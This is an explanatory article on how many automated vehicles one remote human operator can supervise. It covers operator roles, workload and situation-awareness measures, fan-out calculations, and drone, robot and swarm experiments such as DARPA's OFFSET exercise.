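# Human supervision of automated vehicles: operator training, experience and the number of vehicles per operator

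## What supervising automated vehicles involves and how success is measured

In human supervision of automated vehicles, a person called the operator, usually at a remote desk, oversees cars, drones or ground robots that do most of their own steering and navigation. Operators watch for trouble, resolve questions that the vehicle's software cannot, and occasionally take the controls. Engineers call the general arrangement supervisory control. *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision*, a NASA presentation (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024), uses a definition from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which a person sets goals for a computer now and then and the computer runs the moment-to-moment control loop through its own sensors and motors.

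Driverless vehicles need operators because their software works only on certain roads, in certain weather and at certain speeds (its "operational design domain"). Even then, a vehicle will eventually encounter something it cannot classify, such as a giant model dog on top of a car on a motorway. The usual safe response is to stop, but Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) point out in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that a car stopped in a line of traffic can itself be a hazard. Somebody then has to get it moving again.

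A simulation in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) shows a supervision shift in its simplest form. Each of 24 participants watched a 50-inch screen divided into three, five, seven or nine video feeds, one for each automated car driving around Coventry. Every feed had a coloured border, a line of text from the car, and a stopwatch that ran whenever the car was stationary. If one of nine cars stops behind a queue, its border turns amber after ten seconds and the text reads "Stopped In Congestion - Possible Assistance Needed". The operator has to notice this among the nine feeds, work out whether the queue is ordinary traffic or a blocked road, decide whether to wait, and then act, which in this experiment meant assigning the car to a second operator. Meanwhile, the other eight cars keep driving. Most stops need no action, and the average one lasted about 20 seconds and ended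 by itself.

Sheridan gives the supervisor five roles, which Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) list in order in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*: planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which applies the same framework to people supervising coding software, adds the loops between these roles. After an intervention, the supervisor may go straight back to instructing, or may learn something and plan differently next time. Chen and colleagues note that the need to intervene depends on how good the planning and instruction were. Different people can hold these roles in a vehicle fleet, so an operator may be busy because someone else chose a poor route.

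### Monitoring, assisting and driving

Remote operators do three kinds of work, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about how many vehicles one person can handle. In remote monitoring, the operator watches for vehicles that need help. In remote assistance, the operator answers a question or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes or accelerates directly. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a range of designs for remote assistance and remote driving. At one end, the operator does all the driving with a steering wheel and pedals. In the middle, the operator clicks waypoints on a map or picks one of several computed paths. At the other end, the operator only draws a polygon around an object to tell the software it can ignore that object.

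Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, propose distinguishing assisting from driving by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software. An operator is assisting if the input goes to the stages that perceive the scene or plan a path, and driving if it goes directly to the controllers or actuators. The type of control desk therefore does not determine which kind of work the operator is doing. Someone turning a steering wheel could still only be assisting, if the software treats the movement as information that the person would go around an object rather than as a steering command.

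Monitoring is harder to classify. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts watching the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving and excludes such interventions from remote assistance. A person who watches several cars, ready to press an emergency-stop button, is a monitor in Majstorović and colleagues' scheme but a remote driver in BSI's. The classification matters for staffing because few people would accept one person driving nine cars at once.

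American companies mostly say that their remote staff assist vehicles and do not drive them. Seven companies described their practice in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's specialists can give its driverless trucks only information or advice. Tesla wrote that, as a last resort, an operator may take over a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo wrote that its agents do not monitor vehicles but answer requests, usually within seconds, and then return to a shared pool. The companies treat assistance as something the vehicle can safely do without. MITRE (2025), an American non-profit research organisation, instead recommends developing and running remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it adds no risk.

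Each kind of work demands attention differently, so a ratio of vehicles to operators that holds for one may not hold for another. A remote driver can drive only one vehicle at a time. An assistant attends to each vehicle briefly, when it needs help, while a monitor watches all the vehicles continuously, including those that are fine. One job can also turn into another. Shi and colleagues say that an assistant who sends a vehicle into an area its software would not have entered must keep monitoring until the vehicle is back within its limits, so a ten-second answer becomes several minutes of monitoring.

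Published estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise vary widely. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell report a range of two to 12 in earlier work, which they attribute to studies that did not separate monitoring from hands-on interaction. Chancey and Politowicz answer the question with a quotation, "it depends", and collect figures ranging from two aircraft per operator in one experiment to 24 delivery drones per operator at the company Zipline.

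### Which vehicles the ratio counts

The operator-to-vehicle ratio is the number of vehicles for which each operator is responsible. Researchers write it as 1:N for one operator with N vehicles and m:N for a team of m operators who share N vehicles and can hand them to one another. A related quantity, fan-out, is a calculated estimate of how many vehicles one person could handle. N can mean the number of vehicles assigned to the operators, the number being driven, or the number that need help at the same moment.

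Waymo's number of vehicles per agent depends heavily on which vehicles are counted. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Not all of those vehicles were on the road. The fleet drove about four million miles a week, or some 24,000 miles in an average hour. If a robotaxi averages 15 mph while working (an assumption, not a Waymo figure), about 1,600 vehicles were driving at an average moment, and the ratio drops to about 23. The number of vehicles waiting for an answer at once would be the best measure of an agent's work, but nobody outside the companies knows it. All seven companies in Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry refused to disclose how often their operators step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Even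 a count of requests would overstate how often vehicles need an agent, because Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

Bogg and Birrell's simulation included about one stop per car every ten minutes that was meant to prompt an intervention. These stops lasted 51 seconds on average, so a given car is in one about 8.5% of the time. With nine cars assigned and all nine active, the average number in such a stop at any moment is only about 0.8. But if the stops are independent of each other, two or more cars are in such stops at once a little over a sixth of the time.

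### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Most studies do not measure interventions alone. They also measure the state of the operator, under two headings.

Workload is the demand that a task places on a person. The standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. It is cheap, but people usually fill it in after a trial, so a single score covers both quiet and frantic periods. Wearable sensors record heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity continuously, but stress or movement can raise heart rate as easily as thinking can. A third method is to give the operator a second task and measure how much performance on it suffers, on the assumption that attention spent on the vehicles is unavailable for the second task. Chancey and Politowicz used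 a task of this type, though mainly as an interruption. Participants had to say whether a shape on the screen was in the same position as the one three shapes earlier, and the researchers scored accuracy and response time.

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on. The usual definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. An operator may see that a car has stopped (level one) without realising that the road ahead is closed (level two) or that the car behind is about to run out of room (level three). In one experiment that Chancey and Politowicz cite, students watched up to three vehicle videos at once, and interruptions impaired their understanding without significantly affecting what they perceived.

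The best-known probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment, asks questions and checks the answers against what was happening. In the NASA study, three such probes of 75 seconds each interrupted or followed a ten-minute scenario. The questions included where every aircraft was and which sector a given aircraft would enter next. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, the experimenter instead asks questions while the work continues. Experimenters can't freeze traffic on a public road, so for studies there Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, recommend eye trackers and trained observers.

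Researchers can also ask people how aware they felt, usually with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Linkov and Vanžura report Endsley's finding that self-ratings do not correlate with SAGAT scores. She concluded that self-ratings measure confidence in one's awareness, which is a serious limitation because an operator who is confident but has lost track of the situation is especially dangerous. SART also overlaps with workload because its score is understanding minus the difference between the demand of the situation and the attention the person can supply. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that watching aerial vehicles gave lower SART scores and higher workload than watching ground vehicles. Part of the difference in SART scores came from higher ratings of demand, so the two results are not independent.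 However, touch warnings in the same study raised rated awareness without changing workload, which shows that the two measures are not identical.

Awareness and mental load tend to be linked. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), participants at a remote-assistance workstation rated their awareness slightly lower as their mental load rose, even on routine and well-practised tasks. But neither state is the outcome that matters to passengers. An operator who understands the scene perfectly can still press the button too late, and one who barely understands it can do the right thing because the car sent a clear message. Low workload might mean that the operator has attention to spare or has stopped paying attention.

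### Measuring interventions

An intervention counts as successful only if the operator steps in when needed, does so in time, and takes an action that improves the outcome.

The operator must first notice a problem in time, which gets harder the longer a quiet watch lasts (the vigilance decrement). The time available depends on the kind of work. Aurora says that its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers their request, so a slow answer causes a delay. A remote driver who brakes late, however, may cause a crash.

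The operator must then decide correctly. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings, as relayed by Markey's office, a remote agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

Lastly, the operator has to send the correct command to the correct vehicle, and the vehicle's path has to actually be clear. The overall success rate is the product of the rates at each step, so an operator who notices 95% of problems in time, decides correctly on 90% of those and carries out 95% of those decisions properly succeeds about 81% of the time.

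Operators can also do harm by intervening unnecessarily. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes field trials by Robinson and colleagues that compared search-and-rescue robots with and without human operators. Some interventions usefully sent robots to new ground or helped them through difficult terrain, while others were unneeded or did harm. Counting the problems an operator catches is therefore not enough to measure success.

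Take 100 stops, of which five need help. The operator catches 90% of those five, and wrongly reacts to 10% of the other 95.

| | Operator intervenes | Operator leaves the vehicle alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 stops that need help | 4.5 hits | 0.5 misses |
| 95 stops that do not | 9.5 unnecessary interventions | 85.5 correctly left alone |

Two out of three of this operator's interventions are unnecessary, despite the operator's apparent accuracy, because harmless stops vastly outnumber those that need help and even a small error rate on them produces many errors. The proportion rises as vehicles improve and fewer stops need help. If only one stop in 100 needs help, the same operator makes 0.9 useful interventions and 9.9 unnecessary ones per 100 stops. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. An unnecessary intervention may waste half a minute, while a missed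 one may leave a car across a railway line.

True error rates are difficult to measure because someone has to judge which stops needed help. Bogg and Birrell's participants intervened 92% of the time when the car's message requested it and held back 94% of the time when it did not. These figures measure agreement with the message, so they could be just as high if the message were wrong. Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (a correlation of 0.83), and over half of all unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out.

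Participants intervened more often when Bogg and Birrell removed the amber alert border, both at stops designed to prompt intervention and at stops they should have ignored. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems without it. The border seems to have changed how willing participants were to act, not how well they told the two kinds of stop apart. The stops without the border always came at the end of a car's video, so timing may explain some of the difference. If only correct interventions had been counted, removing the border would have looked like an improvement.

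Companies' measures have a similar gap. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional's letter names successful completion and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. These measures only cover what happens after a request arrives, so they miss vehicles that should have called for help and did not. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, quoted in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, worries about such a vehicle "driving confused without realizing it".

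There are three views on what limits the number of vehicles one operator can supervise. The first is that human attention caps the number, the second is that the number matters little if the autonomy is reliable enough, and the third is that vehicles should request help instead of having people watch them. The views differ on whether operators intervene better when they supervise fewer vehicles, how much operators benefit from experience and training, and what happens when many vehicles need help at once.

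## The view that human attention limits the number of vehicles

People solve hard problems one at a time. An operator can switch quickly between vehicles, but while working out why one drone has lost a sensor, the operator is not solving problems with the others. Every vehicle needs this kind of attention now and then, so each added vehicle uses part of a fixed supply. Better software reduces the attention each vehicle needs, but not to zero, because the operator still has to check the vehicles that are working properly. On this view, there is a limit to the number of vehicles one operator can supervise, and it should be possible to calculate that limit.

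### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set out the standard calculation. They imagine a simple robot that travels in the compass direction the user gives it until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The neglect time is how long the robot can work after each instruction before its performance drops below the level the user will accept. The interaction time is how long the user then needs to get the robot going again.

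Take a vehicle with a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds. It goes through a cycle of 140 seconds and occupies the operator for 20 of them, or one seventh of the time. Seven such vehicles would occupy the operator completely. In general:

share of attention per vehicle = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

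In the example, the fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. Six vehicles are running by themselves while the operator works on the seventh, which accounts for the "+ 1". A car steered by hand has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one, as expected.

Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but a high fan-out does not guarantee a good system, because improving one of these times can worsen the other or slow the task. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the user has less free time than before. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, since it takes longer to reach the next rock, but it then takes longer to reach its target too.

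Seven is also an idealised figure, because it assumes that each vehicle needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one, leaving the operator no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Applying that limit to the example reduces seven vehicles to 4.9.

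### Adding the time that vehicles spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell were interested in military drones, where a slow response can mean a lost aircraft. They thought the formula left out the time vehicles spend waiting for a person, and they identified three sources of this delay.

- **Waiting during an interaction.** The operator is dealing with the vehicle but has not yet worked out a solution and sent it.
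- **Waiting in a queue.** Two vehicles need help at about the same time, and one of them waits while the operator deals with the other.
- **Waiting unnoticed.** The vehicle needs help and the operator does not realise it. This can last anywhere from seconds to minutes.

Interaction time already includes the waiting during an interaction, so Cummings and Mitchell add only the other two:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

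If each vehicle in the example waits 20 seconds per cycle, fan-out falls from 7 to 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation with four drones, including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator.

The correction penalizes leaving vehicles in trouble rather than measuring how busy the operator is. While one vehicle waits in a queue, the operator is working on another, and the formula has already counted that work as interaction time. A vehicle that waits unnoticed takes up no attention, even though it needs some. The operator in the example therefore does not run out of time at four vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell put waiting in the denominator because the interaction should have been happening during that time, and they present the result as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles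 a person could control.

Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, which the formula is supposed to find. A single vehicle never has to queue. If problems arise at random and vary in difficulty, with the same averages of 120 and 20 seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait in the queue of about 11 seconds per problem for an operator with four vehicles and about 32 seconds for an operator with seven. Only about five of the seven vehicles are running properly at any moment. A waiting time measured with four vehicles is therefore a poor guide to the wait with seven, and this calculation leaves out the larger queues that form across a fleet.

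### The early drone experiments

The first experiments on this question used few vehicles. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) summarises two by Ruff and colleagues. In one, operators handled one, two or four simulated drones. Some controlled them manually, while others had software that acted only with their consent ("management by consent") or unless they vetoed it in time ("management by exception"). Under manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of drones rose. Management by consent gave the best performance and situation awareness, although operators did not always rate its workload as lower.

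In the other experiment, Ruff and colleagues compared two drones with four and found higher workload and lower performance with four. This time it made no difference whether the software needed consent to act or acted unless vetoed, apparently because people didn't use the veto system as its designers had intended. When the software announced its next action, they usually did it themselves before the software could, so it saved them no work. In a follow-up that always used four drones, shortening the time allowed for a veto raised workload and lowered performance.

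Wickens's group, which included Dixon, used a similar simulator with two drones. Mitchell and colleagues conclude from this work, as from Ruff's, that operators coped with these numbers as long as they had basic decision support, and did significantly worse with more manual systems. They contrast this with an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, in which US Navy personnel managed up to 12 simulated Tomahawk missiles. A missile requires much less work from the operator than a drone because it needs no help to stay stable and never has to land.

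In the MIT experiment behind the waiting-time correction, every operator supervised four drones, with one of four levels of decision support. Twelve people took part, three at each level. Most were military officers or officer cadets, nine had flown aircraft, and none had operated military drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each supervised two 30-minute missions to destroy 19 targets within set time windows. One mission had seven events that forced a change of plan, such as a new threat or a failed drone, and the other had 13.

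| Level of support | What the software did | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed each drone's schedule in a text table | Middling scores; high workload even in the quieter mission |
| Passive | Showed the schedules as coloured timelines | Middling scores |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested changes | Worst scores in the busier mission |
| Super-active | Showed the timelines, and armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds | Best scores and least total waiting |

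The poor result for active support surprised Mitchell and colleagues. The software was meant to save operators' attention by warning them of busy periods several minutes ahead, but they responded by trying to perfect the whole schedule. They kept asking permission to move target deadlines and neglected drones that needed attention immediately. Across all levels, operators wrongly destroyed eight targets that commanders had removed from the plan, seven of them in the busier mission. These errors were more common at the manual and super-active levels, but eight are too few to establish a difference between levels.

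The most important result for the attention view is that vehicles spent most of their waiting time unnoticed. Across the missions, they waited an average of 264 seconds unnoticed, compared with 82 seconds during an interaction and 35 seconds in a queue. Unnoticed waiting made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter mission and 72% in the busier one. More automation reduced waiting during interactions, but its effect on unnoticed waiting was not statistically significant. This suggests that operators lose track of vehicles before they run out of time to deal with them. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the number of vehicles a person can supervise has an inherent limit, however autonomous the vehicles are.

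The data are too limited to support so broad a conclusion. With three people at each level of automation, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on unnoticed waiting. The researchers inferred whether an operator had noticed a problem from mouse clicks, screenshots and notes, so they could mistake someone who was still thinking about a problem for someone who had missed it. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so problems arrived that much faster than they would on a real mission. Unnoticed waiting had a correlation of -0.89 with the performance score, but part of that relationship comes from the scoring, since a missed target both lost points and automatically added 30 seconds of waiting. Above all, every operator had four drones, so the experiment shows how people divide their attention among four vehicles, and the capacities calculated from it are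 extrapolations.

Experiments that vary the number of vehicles give more direct evidence. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009), operators carried out a search-and-rescue task with four, eight or 12 robots. Performance on the full task improved from four to eight robots and worsened from eight to 12, while workload rose throughout and performance per robot fell. In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues searched the literature and built a model around the same pattern, in which each added vehicle brings a smaller gain and eventually a loss.

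A plateau like this can also come from the task rather than the operator, as Olsen and Goodrich point out. If there are only two targets to find, a third robot adds nothing, and if all the robots start in one corner, they get in each other's way. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, however, the steady rise in workload suggests that the operators were at least part of the reason.

### Experienced military operators

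Most of these experiments used people who were new to the work. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) recruited reserve soldiers with years of experience, mostly on military drones, for four linked studies in a simulated control room. An experienced operator could supervise the technical health of about 15 aircraft but could run the missions of no more than three.

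The health-monitoring study used the same five operators throughout. They began by monitoring five aircraft with a paper checklist, comparing 13 readings from each aircraft with the permitted values for that stage of the flight. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The operators found this exhausting within an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

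Porat and colleagues then improved the display in steps. When the screen marked each reading as normal, borderline or faulty and showed all the aircraft at once, the time per aircraft fell to two minutes and operators typically detected a fault in five seconds. They did as well with ten aircraft. When the readings were grouped under four icons per aircraft, operators kept control until the 17th aircraft arrived. A map with a single icon for each aircraft, plus an alert for any that left its route, again let them supervise 15 to 17 aircraft and cut the time to notice a wrong route from three minutes to five seconds.

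Porat and colleagues next added graphs of each reading over time, and operators could then trace a fault to its source in under five minutes in 95% of cases. But using the graphs took attention, and the number of aircraft they could manage fell to ten. The same five people could manage five, 15 or ten aircraft, depending on the display and on whether they had to spot faults or explain them. Practice may account for some of the early gains, since everyone worked through the versions in sequence, at least a month apart.

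Running a mission was much harder. Porat and colleagues first had ten operators track a moving vehicle through a city with either one drone or a linked pair, in which the second drone positioned itself according to the first. The operators kept the target locked for 42% of the time with the pair, compared with 31% with one drone. Many used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close one. Porat and colleagues then gave them three drones and three jobs: guarding a building, following a suspicious vehicle and scanning a shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended, and the other three succeeded only in part.

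In the third study, teams competed against single operators. Both had to watch a building, report every vehicle that entered or left, and follow any suspicious one. Only the single operators had a toolkit, which could, for example, move a camera automatically through a list of points or link two drones together.

| Measure | Two operators, two aircraft | One operator with toolkit, two aircraft | Three operators, three aircraft | One operator with toolkit, three aircraft |
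|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle exits | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed vehicle entrances | 3% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed suspicious vehicles | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Duplicate reports of the same vehicle | 15% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| Time for the mission to stabilise | 10 min | 2 min | 13 min | 3.5 min |

With two aircraft, adding a second operator hardly helped, and the team members described the work as calm to the point of boredom. With three aircraft, the team missed significantly less than the single operator, as one would expect if attention was running short. But it needed three times the staff, made duplicate reports at three times the rate and took almost four times as long to settle down. It might have coordinated better if it had had its own tools. With four aircraft, some single operators felt lost and ignored one of the video feeds, while the four-person teams talked constantly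 and reported the same vehicles many times.

In one study, most operators could not cope with three drones watching three separate places. In the other, a single operator with the toolkit missed about 3% of arrivals and departures when three drones watched one building. Porat and colleagues conclude that one person does better than a team when the video feeds overlap, because a team would have to coordinate, and that a team does better when the feeds are unrelated. Their working target is two drones per operator, three on demand, and up to six for supervision alone where the areas are connected.

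The last study used slow ground vehicles patrolling a fence. When one person drove and another watched the cameras for hazards, the pair missed 3% of obstacles and 2% of hazards on the fence. When one person did both jobs for one vehicle, the misses rose to 6% and 5%, and the time to identify a hazard on the fence rose from three seconds to nine. When one person only watched the cameras of five vehicles, the misses were 4% and 3%. Only three people took part in these single-operator conditions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, doing both jobs for one vehicle was harder than watching the cameras of five, which is difficult to reconcile with any rule based on the number of vehicles. A rule based on attention fits much better, since the operator who both drove and watched had to switch constantly between different kinds of thinking.

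### Mixed vehicle types

The simple formula applies to identical vehicles. For a mixed group, one can add up the share of the operator's attention that each vehicle takes and check that the total does not exceed one. Suppose an operator has drones like those in the earlier example, which each take one seventh of the operator's time, and ground robots that need 20 seconds of help after every 40 seconds alone, which each take a third. Two robots and two drones take up 95% of the operator's time, so a third drone would be too many. These four vehicles therefore need almost as much of the operator's time as seven drones, which would take up all of it.

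This sum ignores the effort of switching between types of vehicle, which have different controls, speeds and ways of failing. Which type is harder to supervise also depends on the task. In the hazard-monitoring experiment described earlier, operators had a higher workload when watching aerial vehicles than when watching ground vehicles. Porat and colleagues argue that ground vehicles are harder to navigate, because a position error of a metre or two can be crucial on the ground but hardly matters in the air.

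Mixing types of vehicle can sometimes help. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues (2008) built a simulation of mixed teams, checked it against an experiment and used it to predict how various combinations would perform. A related simulation study, *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007), found that the effect of switching from a uniform team to a mixed one depended heavily on how much busier or less busy it made the operator. A mixed team that left the operator less busy could do better than a uniform one if the operator used a suitable strategy for choosing which vehicle to attend to. A planner who adds a new type of vehicle therefore needs to know how much attention it takes and how the operator will prioritize it against the other vehicles.

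### How well the model holds up

Fan-out depends on average neglect time and average interaction time, which don't show when operators will have trouble. One vehicle might always need help after 120 seconds, while another needs it after 10 seconds half the time and after 230 seconds the other half. Both have an average neglect time of 120 seconds and the same fan-out, but in a group of the second kind, several vehicles will sometimes need help almost at once. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme write in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that neglect time and interaction time are valuable but "not rich enough" to predict many relevant aspects of vehicle behaviour.

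One method replaces the averages with records of what happened in a team: how a vehicle's condition changed while the operator helped it, how it changed when left alone, how long the operator took to move on, and which vehicle the operator chose next. A simulation then uses these records to model new missions. In a search-and-rescue study, Crandall and colleagues used this method to describe the team's behaviour accurately and to predict how changes to the interface and to the vehicles' autonomy would affect performance. The method still treats the operator's attention as limited, but it no longer assumes that two numbers can describe that limit. Because the records have to come from a working system, the method is less useful for deciding how many operators to hire for a system that does not yet exist.

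Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the vehicle. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it without a user, by putting simulated robots in random places and timing how long they made progress. The figures were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots heading for a dead end before they got stuck, and set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring the time from a user's command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command. That worked better, but a distrustful operator will produce a lower figure than a trusting one with the same robot.

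Interaction time has a similar problem. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. Choosing and remembering should both take longer as the number of robots grows. If the 20 seconds in the example came from a trial with two vehicles and rose to 30 seconds with more vehicles, fan-out would fall from seven to five, even without any waiting time.

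The number of vehicles one person can supervise also depends on the task, because a robot can go unattended for longer in a field with few obstacles than in a crowded one. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz (2004) concluded that one person could control two semi-autonomous ground vehicles in arid or wooded terrain, based on how long operators needed to understand the situation and how long different interventions took. This result is specific to those vehicles and terrains, and to the autonomy of 2004.

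Progress in autonomy is the most serious objection to a fixed limit. Porat and colleagues' review of earlier experiments found that operators controlled four or five vehicles when the software needed their consent to act, and eight to 12 when it acted unless they objected. The formula allows for further growth. If the vehicle in the example could run unattended for 1,200 seconds instead of 120, fan-out would rise from seven to 61, or to 31 with 20 seconds of waiting. Inattention can still reduce capacity when software does more of the work, as the 36% loss at the highest level of automation in the MIT experiment shows, but a loss of that size would offset only part of such an increase.

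For the ceiling to stay at seven while neglect time rose tenfold, each vehicle would have to wait an average of three minutes per problem. That could happen, because an operator who has watched dozens of healthy vehicles for hours might well be slow to notice a problem with one of them, and the MIT results suggest that operators lose the most time in noticing problems. But the limit would then depend on how people behave when little happens and on whether the vehicle can raise an alarm, and dividing one duration by another can't predict either. Finding out whether the number of vehicles still matters requires experiments with much more reliable vehicles, such as the study of delivery drones by Oregon State University and the company Wing.

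## The view that reliable autonomy makes the number matter little

Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks that organisations pay too much attention to the number of vehicles per operator. A modern delivery drone plans its own route, avoids obstacles and lands without help, so its operator has little to do for it. The remaining work comes from events that concern the whole fleet, such as a low-flying helicopter in the delivery area, a rising wind or a radio call. The operator has to notice the wind only once, whether 30 drones are in the air or 80. If Adams is right, workload depends mainly on events and communication, and extra vehicles add little to it.

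*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) attributes the opposite theory, that the number of vehicles matters a lot, to work on ground robots in the early 2010s. The theory is older than that, and much of the early evidence came from experiments with simulated drones, including those by Ruff and colleagues and by Mitchell and colleagues. But those drones needed far more decisions from their operators than a delivery drone does now.

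How much the number matters depends on how often a vehicle needs individual attention. Suppose that each problem with a drone takes the operator one minute to solve:

| Each drone needs help once every | Operator's time taken up by 27 drones | Operator's time taken up by 76 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flight hour | 45% | 127% |
| 10 flight hours | 4.5% | 13% |
| 100 flight hours | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Fleet size determines whether one person can do the job if each drone needs help every hour, but if each needs it every hundred hours, going from 27 drones to 76 adds about 30 seconds to the operator's work each hour. This is consistent with the fan-out formula, so the disagreement is about whether real vehicles are that reliable, and whether people who rarely have to act will notice when a vehicle needs them.

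### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest fleets in this research come from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, started in 2017. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the programme's sixth and last field exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams belonged to one of the two teams that built complete systems for OFFSET.

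The team had about 200 real vehicles and 250 simulated ones. The real ones were small ground rovers and quadcopters that cost $750 to $3,900 each. They searched the town for printed tags that stood for hostile fighters, explosives, intelligence and a high-value target. The commander sat out of sight of the town and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a scale model of the streets and buildings, with icons for the robots.

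In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares commanders to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it. Before a mission, the team wrote a plan in phases, for example surveying the outsides of buildings, then searching the most promising places, then securing the target. The commander started a phase or called a single tactic, such as surveying one building, but did not steer the robots. Software chose nearby robots with the right cameras or equipment, although the commander could also pick particular robots. Each robot found its own way around obstacles. When a drone's battery ran low, another drone could replace it automatically, and a synthetic voice announced when a tactic failed.

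The commander therefore dealt mostly with groups of robots. One picture of the interface shows a mission starting with six groups, which is much closer than 100 to the numbers in the older experiments. The second team's paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, describes a system designed for a single operator with more than 150 vehicles.

 The 2023 paper covers trials of that system at five training sites over four years.

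Adams and colleagues write in their abstract that commanders' estimated workload "frequently" crossed the overload threshold, but in the body of the paper they classify only 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or about 390 estimates across twelve shifts. Both descriptions can be true if the overload came in many short bursts, and Adams has since said that it lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in one mission segment, 95% of estimates were normal and the longest unbroken overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds.

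The consequences of a lapse that long depend on the vehicles. An OFFSET robot left unattended for three and a half minutes usually carried on with its tactic. If it got stuck, the team lost the use of a cheap machine that other robots could replace. The same lapse could be much more serious with cars on a public road.

The estimates are also weak on visual workload, even though commanders supervised mostly by looking. An algorithm calculated the cognitive, speech, auditory and physical parts of workload from sensor recordings, but the visual part came from a model. There were only two commanders, both members of the team and trained on its system. The exercise demonstrated large swarms without comparing them to small ones, so it is good evidence that a trained person can run a mission with 100 robots, but it doesn't show whether 50 would have been easier.

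### Six pilots and up to 96 delivery drones

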